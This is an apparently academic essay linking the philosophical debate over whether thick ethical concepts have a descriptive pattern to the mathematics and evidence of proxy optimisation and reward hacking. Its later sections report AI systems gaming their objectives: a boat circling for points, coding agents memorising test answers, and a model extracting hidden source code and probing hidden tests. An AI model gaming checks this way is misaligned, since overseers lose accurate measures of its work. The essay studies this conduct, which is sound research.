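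McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, use the example of tin openers, which are physical objects that physics cannot group together. They suggest that the facts that give people reasons to act may likewise form no group in descriptive terms. But tin openers have in common that people make and use them to open tins, and this fact about the users can be stated without evaluating anything. Similarly, if a shared response unites pious acts, those acts all produce that response in people with a certain upbringing, and a psychologist could study this property without admiring piety.

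Defenders of McDowell can answer that people sometimes respond wrongly, so what unites the pious acts would have to be the response of people who judge *well*, and "well" is an evaluative word. This answer makes the McDowellian reply the most damaging of the four. But it moves the pattern more than it removes it, because someone who wanted to describe the pious acts would first have to describe the people whose verdicts count. It is an open question whether that can be done in descriptive terms.

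McDowell held that there need not be a pattern, while Jackson, Pettit and Smith hold that there must be one. Tsu concludes only that the latter three have not shown that a pattern must exist, and does not claim that the four replies disprove its existence.

### Analyses that leave part of the pattern to evaluation

If insiders have grasped a pattern, it is puzzling that McDowell's outsider cannot grasp it too. Elstein and Hurka (2009) offer an explanation in *From thick to thin*. They accept McDowell's premise that nobody can work out the extension of an important thick concept without making some evaluations, but they object that he considered only analyses in which the description alone fixes the extension. Ethnic slurs fit that model, since the description picks out a nationality and the evaluation only adds contempt. Elstein and Hurka think the concepts in dispute fit two other models.

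In the first, which the earlier analysis of "tactful" used, the meaning specifies only a *type* of good-making property. Elstein and Hurka's example is "distributively just". To call a distribution just is to say that it is good, and that it has some properties, belonging to it as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. An egalitarian thinks the relevant property is equality, while someone else thinks it is proportion to merit. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, these two people share one concept of justice and disagree about what makes distributions good. If the description alone settled which distributions are just, they would have different concepts, and when they argued over whether a particular division of an estate was just, they would not be disagreeing about whether a single concept applied to it.

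The specified type still excludes a lot. Nobody can properly call helping a stranger "distributively just", or call a distribution just on the grounds that generous people brought it about. Dancy had objected to a similar proposal by Allan Gibbard, arguing that any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to be the whole meaning of some term. Elstein and Hurka agree, but point out that in this case the term would cover all distributions, including unjust ones.

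Concepts of virtue need a different analysis, because they contain a second evaluation inside the description. Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "courageous" has three parts:

- The act is good.
- In doing it, the agent accepts harm, or the risk of harm, for the sake of goods greater than the evil of that harm.
- Having this feature makes any act good.

The Spartan soldiers at Thermopylae were courageous in accepting death to save Greek civilisation. A man who risks death by refusing to hand a robber a nickel is foolhardy, because a nickel is not worth the risk. People who disagree about what a goal is worth will therefore disagree about courage. Elstein and Hurka imagine an employee who sacrifices her career to make a purely symbolic protest against something her company has done. Observers who think symbolic acts are valuable in themselves may call her courageous, while those who care only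 about results will call her foolhardy.

The same device improves on the definitions of cruelty that failed earlier. Hilary Putnam pointed out that surgeons before anaesthesia caused great pain without being cruel, and that it may be extremely cruel to debauch a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent, even if the victim never feels pain. Elstein and Hurka suggest that cruelty involves causing some *evil*, out of desire for it or indifference to it. This covers the wasted talent and excludes the surgeons. It also fits Little's examples fairly well, since it excludes the spinal tap and includes the forgotten invitation if the host forgot because she didn't care. The definition still contains an evaluative word, "evil", but it is a thin one that has no meaning specific to cruelty.

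Some concepts need both devices. Benevolence, which is close to kindness, involves a favourable relation to another person's good. What counts as benevolent therefore depends partly on what is good for people. If knowledge is good in itself, wanting someone to know an important truth may be benevolent even if it won't make her happier. It also depends on which relation matters. In a world where the desire to please people regularly caused them pain, that desire would count as benevolent if the intention matters, but not if the results do. The meaning of the word doesn't settle either question, so both have to be answered by evaluation.

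### Why the outsider fails even if there is a pattern

Suppose an outsider has learned that courage has something to do with accepting harm for the sake of a goal. She hears the community praise the Spartans and mock the man with the nickel. To predict what it will say about the symbolic protest, she has to know how much its members think such a protest is worth compared with a career. Their past verdicts about courage may not help, and she is more likely to find the evidence elsewhere in their lives because, as Elstein and Hurka note, the evaluation inside the concept is not specifically about courage. If Greek civilisation was worth dying for, it was also worth promoting in peacetime, when nobody needed to be brave. An outsider who collected all this evidence could in principle predict the verdicts, but by then she would have worked out what the community values and how much, which McDowell's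 outsider, by definition, has not begun to do.

An outsider can miss a pattern that exists because she has looked at too few facts. How badly she fails should depend on the concept. If a community calls all and only equal distributions just, a patient outsider could notice the equality without understanding why anyone cares about it. Elstein and Hurka's claim that evaluation is indispensable is more convincing when applied to someone who works only from the meaning of the word than to someone who can also watch how people use it. It is most plausible for concepts such as courage and kindness, which involve weighing many different goods against each other.

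Elstein and Hurka do not prove that there is a pattern. In a note they say that some property always determines a thick term's extension, because all and only its instances are good-making in the relevant way. This relies on Hare's second requirement, *universalisability*, which McDowell rejected. Elstein and Hurka openly assume it, since they only want to show that reductionists can answer McDowell's argument with their own resources. Stephan Burton's analysis does without it. On his account, equality might make some distributions good and others not, with no narrower property to separate the two groups.

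Elstein and Hurka also accept that if "good" is uncodifiable, then "courageous" must be too, because "good" is part of its analysis. Whether kindness has a pattern then depends on whether goodness has one. That is some progress, because a single account of what is good would help with many thick concepts at once. Elstein and Hurka find it hard to believe, as an opponent could insist, that what counts as good for the purposes of courage has no bearing on what counts as good for the purposes of integrity, which involves sticking to a worthwhile goal. If that were true, someone could know that a goal was worth dying for and still have no idea whether it was worth sticking to despite distractions.

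If they are right, counterfeits exploit the unstated part of a real pattern. Suppose a designer defines courage as accepting danger for the sake of a goal, and a system is built to produce as much of it as possible. The system could persuade people to fight robbers over nickels. The definition is correct but omits the comparison between the goal and the danger, so nothing requires the system to choose goals that are worth the risk. The company that wanted friendship made a similar mistake when it asked for mutual help without specifying that the help should do the other person some good, and its users traded pointless favours. The designers could add that condition, but the system would then need a description of what does people good. If that description was incomplete, users could still collect credits for useless favours that satisfied it.

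## The case that an incomplete specification is enough

It is hard to tell from real cases of courage whether a counterfeit was possible because the definition left out part of a pattern, since nobody has a complete account of courage to compare with the definition. A mathematical model avoids this difficulty. The modeller specifies exactly what makes a state of the world good, leaves part of that out of the system's goal, and works out what the system will do. If the result is a counterfeit, the reason can't be the lack of a pattern, because the modeller specified one.

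### How optimisation removes what the goal omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model of this kind that several later papers develop. A human wants a robot to improve the world. Each state of the world has n numerical features she cares about, and her true utility depends on all of them. The robot's proxy depends on only k < n of them, because listing or measuring everything she cares about would be impractical.

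Resources are limited, so the robot can reach only states whose cost stays within a fixed limit. Raising any feature raises the cost, and each feature has a lower bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that utility, proxy and cost all vary continuously, that raising any feature increases the true utility, and that raising any feature included in the proxy increases the proxy.

Their example is a system that recommends posts and videos. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimises this proxy, utility rises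 at first, levels off and then drops quickly. It ends up below its starting level whichever two features the proxy contains.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem explains the drop. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound in that state.

Suppose the final state left some omitted feature, such as well-being, above its lower bound. The robot could then lower well-being slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy, since the proxy doesn't depend on well-being. The robot could use those resources to increase revenue slightly, which would raise the proxy. So the supposed final state did not have the highest possible proxy score, and the robot would not have settled there. The same proof applies to every omitted feature.

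Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not find this surprising, and note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". If a feature adds little value and takes a lot of resources, the best state might contain none of it.

The proof also assumes that the robot can lower one feature without changing the others. Contact and care are hard to separate among ordinary friends, who write to each other because they care. If every achievable state with a lot of contact also had a lot of care, care would survive even though the proxy left it out. The theorem therefore applies to friendship only if the optimiser can produce contact without care, as the app did with its reminders and credits.

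### Attention without care

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, happiness and beauty, but the same numbers can describe the friendship app. Let x be the attention two people pay each other and y be how much each cares what happens to the other. The true value of the relationship is x + y. Neither x nor y can be negative, and together they are limited by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of attention or care uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before.

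The best state divides the resources equally. Then 2ˣ and 2ʸ are both 10, x and y are both about 3.32, and the relationship is worth about 6.64. Suppose instead that the company measures only attention. By the theorem, care ends at zero, where it still uses 1 of the 20 units of resources because 2⁰ = 1. The remaining 19 units go to attention, which reaches about 4.25, so the relationship is worth about 4.25.

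Whether this is a loss depends on where the pair started. A pair that began at (3, 3) had a relationship worth 6 and loses 1.75, while a pair that began at (2, 2) had one worth 4 and gains 0.25.

The theorem applies whatever route the system takes to the final state. This is one possible route from (3, 3):

| Attention | Care | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
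| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The starting state uses only 16 of the 20 available units, so the system first puts the 4 spare units into attention, and the relationship improves. After that, attention can increase only if care decreases. Giving up the first unit of care adds 0.42 units of attention, the second adds 0.17 and the third adds only 0.08. If the company had checked its results after the first step, it would have seen that attention and friendship had both increased, and might reasonably have concluded that its measure worked.

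A sum such as x + y measures how good a relationship is, but it doesn't determine which relationships are friendships. We can add a rule that two people are friends if their attention and care are both at least 1. This rule is finite and descriptive, and its instances have something obvious in common, so friendship in this model is neither uncodifiable nor shapeless. Yet the system turns a pair of friends into two people who give each other a great deal of attention but don't care about each other at all.

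### When the loss is certain

Since removing the omitted features can leave people better off, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition under which it must eventually do harm. Neth calls their condition Compactness. It concerns the set of states that reach at least a given level of utility within the cost limit, ignoring the lower bounds. Compactness holds if this set is closed and bounded for every level of utility. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that exceeds the cost limit or falls below the given level of utility.

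Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when Compactness holds, optimising an incomplete proxy can push utility below any level, as long as an omitted feature can fall far enough. The attention example satisfies the condition. Attention can never exceed about 4.32, however much care the system sacrifices, so utility could fall without limit if care had no lower bound. If care could fall to −1, which might represent mild ill will, the system would end near (4.29, −1), a state worth only 3.29. Even the pair who started at (2, 2) would end up worse off.

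Neth objects that Compactness is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because it does not guarantee a loss given the actual lower bounds. In the original example, care cannot fall below zero, so the pair at (2, 2) gain even though Compactness holds. The theorem shows that optimising a proxy would be terrible if things could get bad enough, but perhaps they can't.

Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function that has a worst possible level. Neth replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of the same sum, which maps every total to a number between 0 and 1 without changing how the states rank. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and optimising attention leads to the same corner, which is worse than (3, 3). Compactness no longer holds, but the same failure occurs, so Compactness does not explain it.

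Neth proposes two replacements. The first, Minimal Balance, requires that in any state with the highest achievable utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimising the proxy cannot lead to the best state. To make the condition plausible, Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget. A good settlement would give something to at least one of the people the proxy leaves out.

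Optimising the proxy can miss the best state and still improve on the present one, as it does for the pair who start at (2, 2). Neth therefore adds a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. A relationship without care is worth at most 4.25, so the condition holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4. When Actual Balance holds, optimising the proxy all the way must leave people worse off than doing nothing. The condition depends only on how the states rank, so the S-shaped function doesn't affect it.

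Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Under the theorem, care falls to zero, and the condition adds only that any state without care is worse than the present one. But the condition turns an abstract worry into a question that people can answer about a particular good. Neth's example is an academic department that maximises its number of publications. Slightly less significant papers might be worth accepting in return for many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for a complete lack of significance. Many people would say the same about friendship without care.

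The size of the loss also matters, because measuring everything is expensive. Neth defines the *ideal proxy loss* as the best achievable utility minus the utility that the proxy leads to, which is about 2.4 in the attention example. If the company could learn to measure and pursue the true value for less than that, doing so would be worthwhile. Otherwise it would do better to keep the flawed proxy, or to leave people alone if they are already well off. These results also cover only the end of the process, not how soon the harm begins, and a system that optimises only a little may do only good.

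### Naming every feature with the wrong weights

A designer might respond by including both attention and care in the proxy. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include every feature people care about and increase with each of them, but trade them off differently than people do. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no feature can increase without another decreasing. If any state on the frontier is bad, some proxy of this kind leads the optimiser to an outcome at least that bad.

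The corner at (4.25, 0) is on the frontier, because adding any care there would require giving up some attention. Suppose the company counts a unit of care as worth a twentieth of a unit of attention. Maximising this proxy leads to the same corner as ignoring care altogether, because a small increase in care there requires giving up about a nineteenth as much attention, slightly more than the twentieth that the care is worth under the proxy. Cross and colleagues give the similar example of a restaurant agent that has accurate data on both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, but may sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

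Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist, and they stress that they have not shown how likely a training process is to produce one. Still, their result shows that more kinds of omission can cause a counterfeit. The descriptive pattern includes the correct weights as well as the features, so a specification that mentions every feature that matters is still incomplete if it leaves out the correct weights.

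### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether improving a proxy could *ever* make things worse, at any stage of optimisation. They work with policies, which are rules that determine how likely a system is to take each action in each situation. A policy's value is the total reward it can expect. Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

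J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the values of a policy under the two functions. In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no two policies in the set are related in this way, the functions are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of which matter equally to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the functions are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, they are unhackable even though she has left out the kitchen, because cleaning one room never gets a higher score than cleaning two. So an incomplete specification isn't always open to gaming.

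This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. On average, it cleans 1.5 rooms and gets a proxy score of 0.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its proxy score rises to 1 but the number of clean rooms falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small adjustments to its probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same value, they must rank all the policies in exactly the same order. A proxy that can't be gamed is therefore either useless or equivalent to the true reward. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not avoid this result. Their abstract omits the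 possibility of equivalence. It simplifies the result to the claim that when a system can choose among all random policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant.

A simpler argument shows why, for a system that can choose at random between complete plans before it starts. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward are unhackable and that neither is constant. They then share a best plan and a worst plan, and the system can achieve any value in between by choosing the best plan with some probability and the worst plan otherwise. If another plan had the same proxy score as a 60 per cent chance of the best plan, but the same true reward as a 40 per cent chance, then a 50 per cent chance would have a lower proxy score and a higher true reward than that plan, and the two functions would be hackable. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every plan, so both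 functions rank all plans alike.

The result is different for finite sets of policies, including the set of all policies that never act at random. Skalse and colleagues show that if at least two policies in the set lead to different behaviour, every reward function has a proxy that cannot be gamed and is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The owner's reward for the attic and the bedroom is an example.

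Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is demanding. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable reward may therefore never be gamed. But the theorem applies to completely definite goals, such as cleaning three rooms. It also doesn't require more of each feature to be better, because the true reward can be any function of the situation and the action.

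### Useless and harmful optimisation

The harm a proxy does also depends on the kind of error it contains. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the error, meaning how common extreme errors are.

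Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this work to errors that depend on the goal. They write the measure M as the goal G plus an error, and model optimisation by selecting only cases where M exceeds a threshold m, then raising m. If goal and error follow a joint normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error, the average G in the selected cases rises without limit as m rises. They call this benign, even though M and G become less correlated among the remaining cases.

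In their other example, G can't fall below zero, extreme errors are fairly common, and the largest errors tend to occur where G is smallest. The average G in the selected cases then shrinks in proportion to 1/mᵇ⁻¹, where m is the threshold and a larger b means that extreme errors are rarer. If b is 3, a threshold ten times higher makes the average G about a hundred times smaller. The goal approaches its minimum as the measure rises, which is the strong form of the law. This would happen in the friendship app if a pair's score combined real friendship with desire for credits, and the pairs who most wanted credits had the least friendship. Almost all the highest-scoring pairs would then be counterfeits.

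Surprisingly, the goal falls faster in this example when extreme errors are rarer. This happens because of how Majka and El-Mhamdi linked the error to the goal, so the example shows that the strong form can occur, but not how often. The example also limits what one can infer from the mild, regressional failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Selecting for a high M can keep raising G if the error is normally distributed, but not if large errors dominate the highest scores.

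### What the models assume about value

The attention example shows that a concept need not be shapeless to be counterfeited. The existence of counterfeit friendship therefore doesn't by itself show that friendship has no descriptive pattern. It is much harder to show that friendship does have one, as the sum of two numbers does.

The assumption most open to challenge in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument is that more of every feature is always better. Holists deny this. They think attention from someone who doesn't care about you may be worse than no attention.

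But Neth points out that the first theorem doesn't need this assumption about true utility. The proof requires only that the proxy increases with the features it includes, and that the cost increases with every feature. Suppose, for example, that the true value of a relationship is x(y − 1). More attention then improves a relationship if care is above 1 and damages it if care is below 1, which is the kind of reversal that holists describe. Optimising attention still ends at (4.25, 0). The pair who started at (2, 2) gained from this when value was a simple sum, but now the value of their relationship falls from 2 to −4.25.

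An omission can therefore still produce a counterfeit even if holism about particular features is true, and holism can make the counterfeit worse. But holism does make the consequences harder to predict. If the omitted feature is flattery, minimizing it might improve a friendship. The theorem implies that flattery will disappear, but deciding whether that is bad requires a judgement about friendship.

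A defender of shapelessness can also object to the choice of features. Beauty, community well-being and the quality of engagement are not clearly descriptive, and designers may leave them out because no description captures them. The mathematics treats well-being as one number among others but does not show whether anyone could define that number in neutral terms. The cleaning robot is a better example for the incomplete-specification side, since whether it has cleaned the kitchen is an ordinary fact.

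The first theorem, like Goodhart's law in general, would hold even if true utility followed no pattern. The robot would still drive care to zero, because its choices depend only on the proxy and the cost. So neither the theorem nor the existence of a counterfeit is evidence about whether the good has a pattern.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, present a model that comes close to the shapeless case, although they describe their subject as preferences too complex to codify. The true reward in their model assigns a definite number to every possible outcome. They derive a lower bound on how many bits of information about the true reward a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to maximise the proxy without causing a catastrophe. The bound multiplies two factors. One reflects how much information it takes to identify a safe outcome,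 and the other reflects how many alternatives the designer must specify in case the agent cannot bring about that outcome. For an agent that maintains software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

These figures depend on the rewards of different outcomes being statistically independent, so that learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation, and they also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward within each group but independent rewards across groups. They argue that the number of bits could still be prohibitive in that version. Friendship would have this grouped structure if it consisted of many unrelated kinds that people had to learn one by one. In the attention example, by contrast,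 the designer could specify the true value completely by writing x + y. A proxy can therefore fail whether the true value has a very simple pattern or almost no pattern.

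## Whether goods such as kindness are gamed for different reasons than ordinary targets

Proxies for very simple goods can fail too, so the difficulty of defining kindness may have nothing to do with its being a value. Väyrynen defends a philosophical version of this idea. He grants that neutral descriptions can't fully capture evaluative concepts, as Kirchin's and Little's examples suggest, but argues that the same is true of non-evaluative concepts.

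### Horses, pain and anatomy

Philosophers famously struggle to analyse even "horse" and "red" in terms that someone could understand without already having those concepts. "Painful" is a clearer example, because nobody seems able to say what a burn, a migraine and a stubbed toe have in common without using the concept of pain. Someone might reply that people take a special interest in pain, so Väyrynen adds terms from morphology, the study of the form of organisms. Disabling a gene may leave a bodily structure unchanged because other genes perform the same function, while destroying a particular group of cells may badly disrupt it. The effect of adding genes or cells also varies with the situation. Biologists may therefore be unable to say, in terms of genes and cells alone, what the structures covered by a morphological term have in common. Kirchin found the same kind of variation in the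 chocolate case, but here it has nothing to do with values.

On Väyrynen's account, description can't fully capture a concept if nobody can say what it applies to without using that concept. If "cruel" is like this, nobody can define cruelty without relying on the concept. But that would be equally true if "cruel" were a descriptive word like "painful".

This undermines the argument that values must be peculiar because attempts to define them fail. But a designer who can't define "horse" can still use the word in a goal and stay within descriptive terms, which isn't true of "cruel". Cruelty could therefore be uncodifiable in descriptive terms when horses are not, even if both words are equally hard to define. The difference matters less for a system that starts from pixels or message logs, because its designer must supply examples or a measurement in either case, and these can be as faulty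 for horses as for cruelty.

Väyrynen also thinks that some of the apparent disorder comes from context. An old bumblebee and an old redwood are nowhere near the same age, so there is no age that all old things share. But when the conversation is about redwoods, the old ones have something simple in common. He suggests that "selfish" works similarly. Suppose that in some context people count as selfish if they prefer some happiness of their own to ten more units of happiness for others. Everyone who passes that threshold shares a feature that we can state without calling anyone selfish. Even good philosophers may share such a feature once a hiring committee has decided how much clarity and originality count.

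If Väyrynen is right, some counterfeits are ordinary mistakes in which a designer applies one context's standard in another. A defender of shapelessness can reply that the standard is neutral only after someone has set it. Setting it for a new context may require the judgement McDowell's outsider lacks.

### Which concepts are special

Philosophers have used shapelessness to attack non-cognitivism and to support holism. Väyrynen presents them with a dilemma. If many ordinary concepts are also shapeless, it is unclear why shapelessness should have dramatic consequences in ethics when it has none elsewhere. For example, perhaps nothing physical unites all pains, but functionalists in the philosophy of mind can accept this, because they think the role a state plays makes it a pain and that very different physical states can play that role. If philosophers claim instead that only evaluative concepts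 are shapeless, they need evidence. They usually cite outrunning, which Väyrynen has explained without mentioning value.

He cites Kirchin as taking the second option, based on a remark that contrasts ethical concepts with "is a monarch". In Kirchin's *Thick Evaluation* (2017), however, a similar remark is part of a criticism. Kirchin asks what would have to be true for no list of descriptions to capture kindness. There would have to be infinitely many *ways* of being kind. Infinitely many kind acts would not be enough, since there are also infinitely many lines and "is a line" seems easy to capture. The only support he can find for the claim that there are infinitely many ways is the chocolate case and others like it, and he thinks people expect such cases to continue forever only if they already assume that no neutral description could capture kindness. He concludes that the usual argument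 begs the question.

In 1993 Dancy drew the line elsewhere, around concepts "whose point is given by some human interest or concern". Väyrynen takes these to include "funny" and "tasty", and perhaps words for tools, such as "knife". The proposal has some appeal, because someone with no interest in cutting might not see why a scalpel and a bread knife belong together. But the morphological terms are a problem for it, because they seem both to resist full description and to serve no such interest. Kirchin reports that by 2006 Dancy had noticed that McDowell's point may extend to any concept that applies to things because other concepts do. That brings Dancy close to Väyrynen's view.

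McDowell can take a bolder way out of the dilemma by agreeing that shapelessness is everywhere and accepting its consequences in every case. This is a form of *quietism*, the view that a practice such as ethics or arithmetic should be judged only by its own standards and needs no outside justification. His remarks on continuing a series of numbers already suggest this view.

Väyrynen replies that this misses his point, which was that shapelessness doesn't have the alleged consequences. Biologists may be unable to group anatomical structures in non-biological terms, but whether biology needs an outside justification is a separate question. He adds that even if this reply fails, defenders of the consequences must accept a sweeping quietism that few of them besides McDowell have shown any liking for.

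Quietism would also be a poor explanation of counterfeits. If arithmetic is uncodifiable in McDowell's sense, then so is the rule "add two", yet programmers routinely specify that rule to computers without getting counterfeit sums. Friendship and addition both depend on shared practice, so that dependence alone can't explain what goes wrong when a company specifies friendship.

### Gaming targets that anyone can define

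The best-known example of proxy gaming in AI is a boat race. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play the computer game *CoastRunners*, using the game's score as the reward. The designers expected a high score to go with racing well. The system instead learned to steer the boat in a small circle, collecting the same three bonus items again and again. It scored highly even though the boat kept crashing, caught fire and never finished the race.

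Whether a boat has finished a race in *CoastRunners*, and how quickly, is a matter of fact. So is success in *Breakout*, an Atari game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Neither goal is evaluative, but *CoastRunners* offered a way to score without racing. Training a system to maximise its score in *Breakout* made it play well because there was no comparable way to score without playing.

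Coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision, provide more recent evidence. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents 30 tasks, from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked features one at a time. A second, hidden set tested the features in combination. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests might separately check that the program can join two tables and that it can group results, while a hidden test requires both in one query. The specification already required everything the hidden tests checked, and for every task a reference program passed both sets.

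Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The measure of gaming was the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three search strategies. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks of fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of more than 25,000. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs.

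Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as gaming, which probably overstates the gaming. An agent may fail the hidden tests because it tried and failed to build a program whose parts work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if inability explained part of the result. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by using coding tasks that cannot be passed honestly, so every pass is a cheat. Stronger models generally cheated more on these tasks. The memorised table is also hard to explain by inability alone.

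METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not say how capable the model was. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR did not publish a cheating percentage, but said that the detected rate was higher than for any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimate depended on how it scored these attempts:

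| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Part of the spread comes from a shortage of long tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

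*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested whether agents cheat because nobody told them not to. It used three machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, such as near-duplicate records that leaked answers. Telling the agents not to cheat lowered the average rate of cheating by only 6.2 percentage points, leaving it above 50 per cent.

A defender of shapelessness might object that these targets are less neutral than they look. METR counts any strategy that a task disallows as cheating, and what counts as a fair solution may depend on unwritten norms. A working compiler is also a tool, so Dancy's 1993 distinction would group it with kindness. The objection has some force against METR's examples but very little against the boat race or the hidden database queries, because someone who didn't care about racing or databases could still check whether the boat finished and whether the query returned the right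 rows.

Gaming also isn't necessarily worse when the target is more evaluative. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on open research questions and wrote papers about them. Writing a good paper is a more evaluative target than passing a test, and seven of eleven people had expected the agents to cherry-pick results or manipulate the statistics. The reviewers who went through the code and the model's raw output found no significant reward hacking. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Two case studies cannot establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that gaming gets worse as targets become more evaluative.

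The boat and the compiler show that real systems, not only mathematical models, game targets that have a clear descriptive pattern. These examples don't settle why proxies for kindness fail. When an agent games the visible tests in *SpecBench*, someone can write the missing tests, as Zhao and colleagues did. Nobody has written a corresponding set of hidden tests for kindness in descriptive terms, perhaps because the work is enormous or because no such tests would be adequate.

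### A matched comparison

Comparing how often systems game kindness with how often they game programming tasks would not show whether they do so for different reasons, because kindness and programming differ in too many ways. Ambiguity alone may have a large effect. *EvilGenie* (2025) measured how often three coding agents wrote the expected test answers directly into their programs. The rates were 0.7, 2.1 and 0 per cent on unambiguous problems and 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 per cent on ambiguous ones. The ambiguous set may have been tiny, since the last three figures match four, three and two problems out of nine. Still, if systems gamed kindness more than arithmetic, it might be because instructions about kindness are less clear.

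A fairer experiment would compare evaluative and non-evaluative targets that are equally complex and equally optimised. Suppose three versions of a model answer letters from people who have had bad news. One is optimised for kind replies, another for replies that a nine-year-old would understand, and a third for replies that follow an invented code of etiquette with dozens of conditions and exceptions. Whether a nine-year-old would understand a reply is hard to define but is not an evaluative question, and the invented code can be stated completely as a descriptive rule.

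The experimenters could not match the targets by the length of their definitions, because it is in dispute whether kindness has a definition. They could instead adjust the invented code until a learner needed about as many examples to master it as kindness, and choose letters on which human judges agreed equally often. Each target's proxy would be a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language model uses to score replies. Before training, all three rubrics should match the human verdicts equally well. The experimenters would then train the same model against each rubric for the same number of steps.

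Researchers have already built many of the tools for this experiment. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that puts known biases into the judging model, so experimenters could give all three judges the same fault. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades replies every 20 training steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger one. If the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's score falls, that is a sign of gaming, because a judge that is always too generous by the same amount would not make the two scores move in opposite directions.

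One common method of checking a training judge would need to change. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the judge with a panel of three stronger models that apply the same rubric. This isolates errors in applying the criteria but cannot detect a missing criterion. For kindness, the judge would have to be compared with people's verdicts on whether the whole reply was kind. For the etiquette code, it could be compared with the rule itself, although using human verdicts there too would keep human error similar across the targets.

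The experimenters would then lengthen each rubric and measure how quickly the gap between proxy and verdict closed. If a large gap remained only for kindness, that would support the assumption Kirchin criticises, that evaluative concepts are special. If one also remained for the replies for nine-year-olds, but not for the etiquette code, Dancy's 1993 grouping would look more plausible. If the gaps closed at the same rate for all three, there would be no sign that being evaluative makes a difference in itself.

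Even if a gap persisted only for kindness, the reason might be that the matching had failed and kindness was more complex than the other targets. Equal gaps would mean that shapelessness wasn't needed to explain why the kind replies went wrong. They would not refute shapelessness itself, which concerns every possible kind act and not just replies to letters.

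## What a longer specification can and cannot fix

Lengthening a rubric, as in the experiment with letters, can close the gap between a proxy and people's verdicts only if some longer description fits the verdicts better. Even if kindness is shapeless, such a description could exist, because things with no deep similarity can still have a short and exact specification.

### Ordering jade

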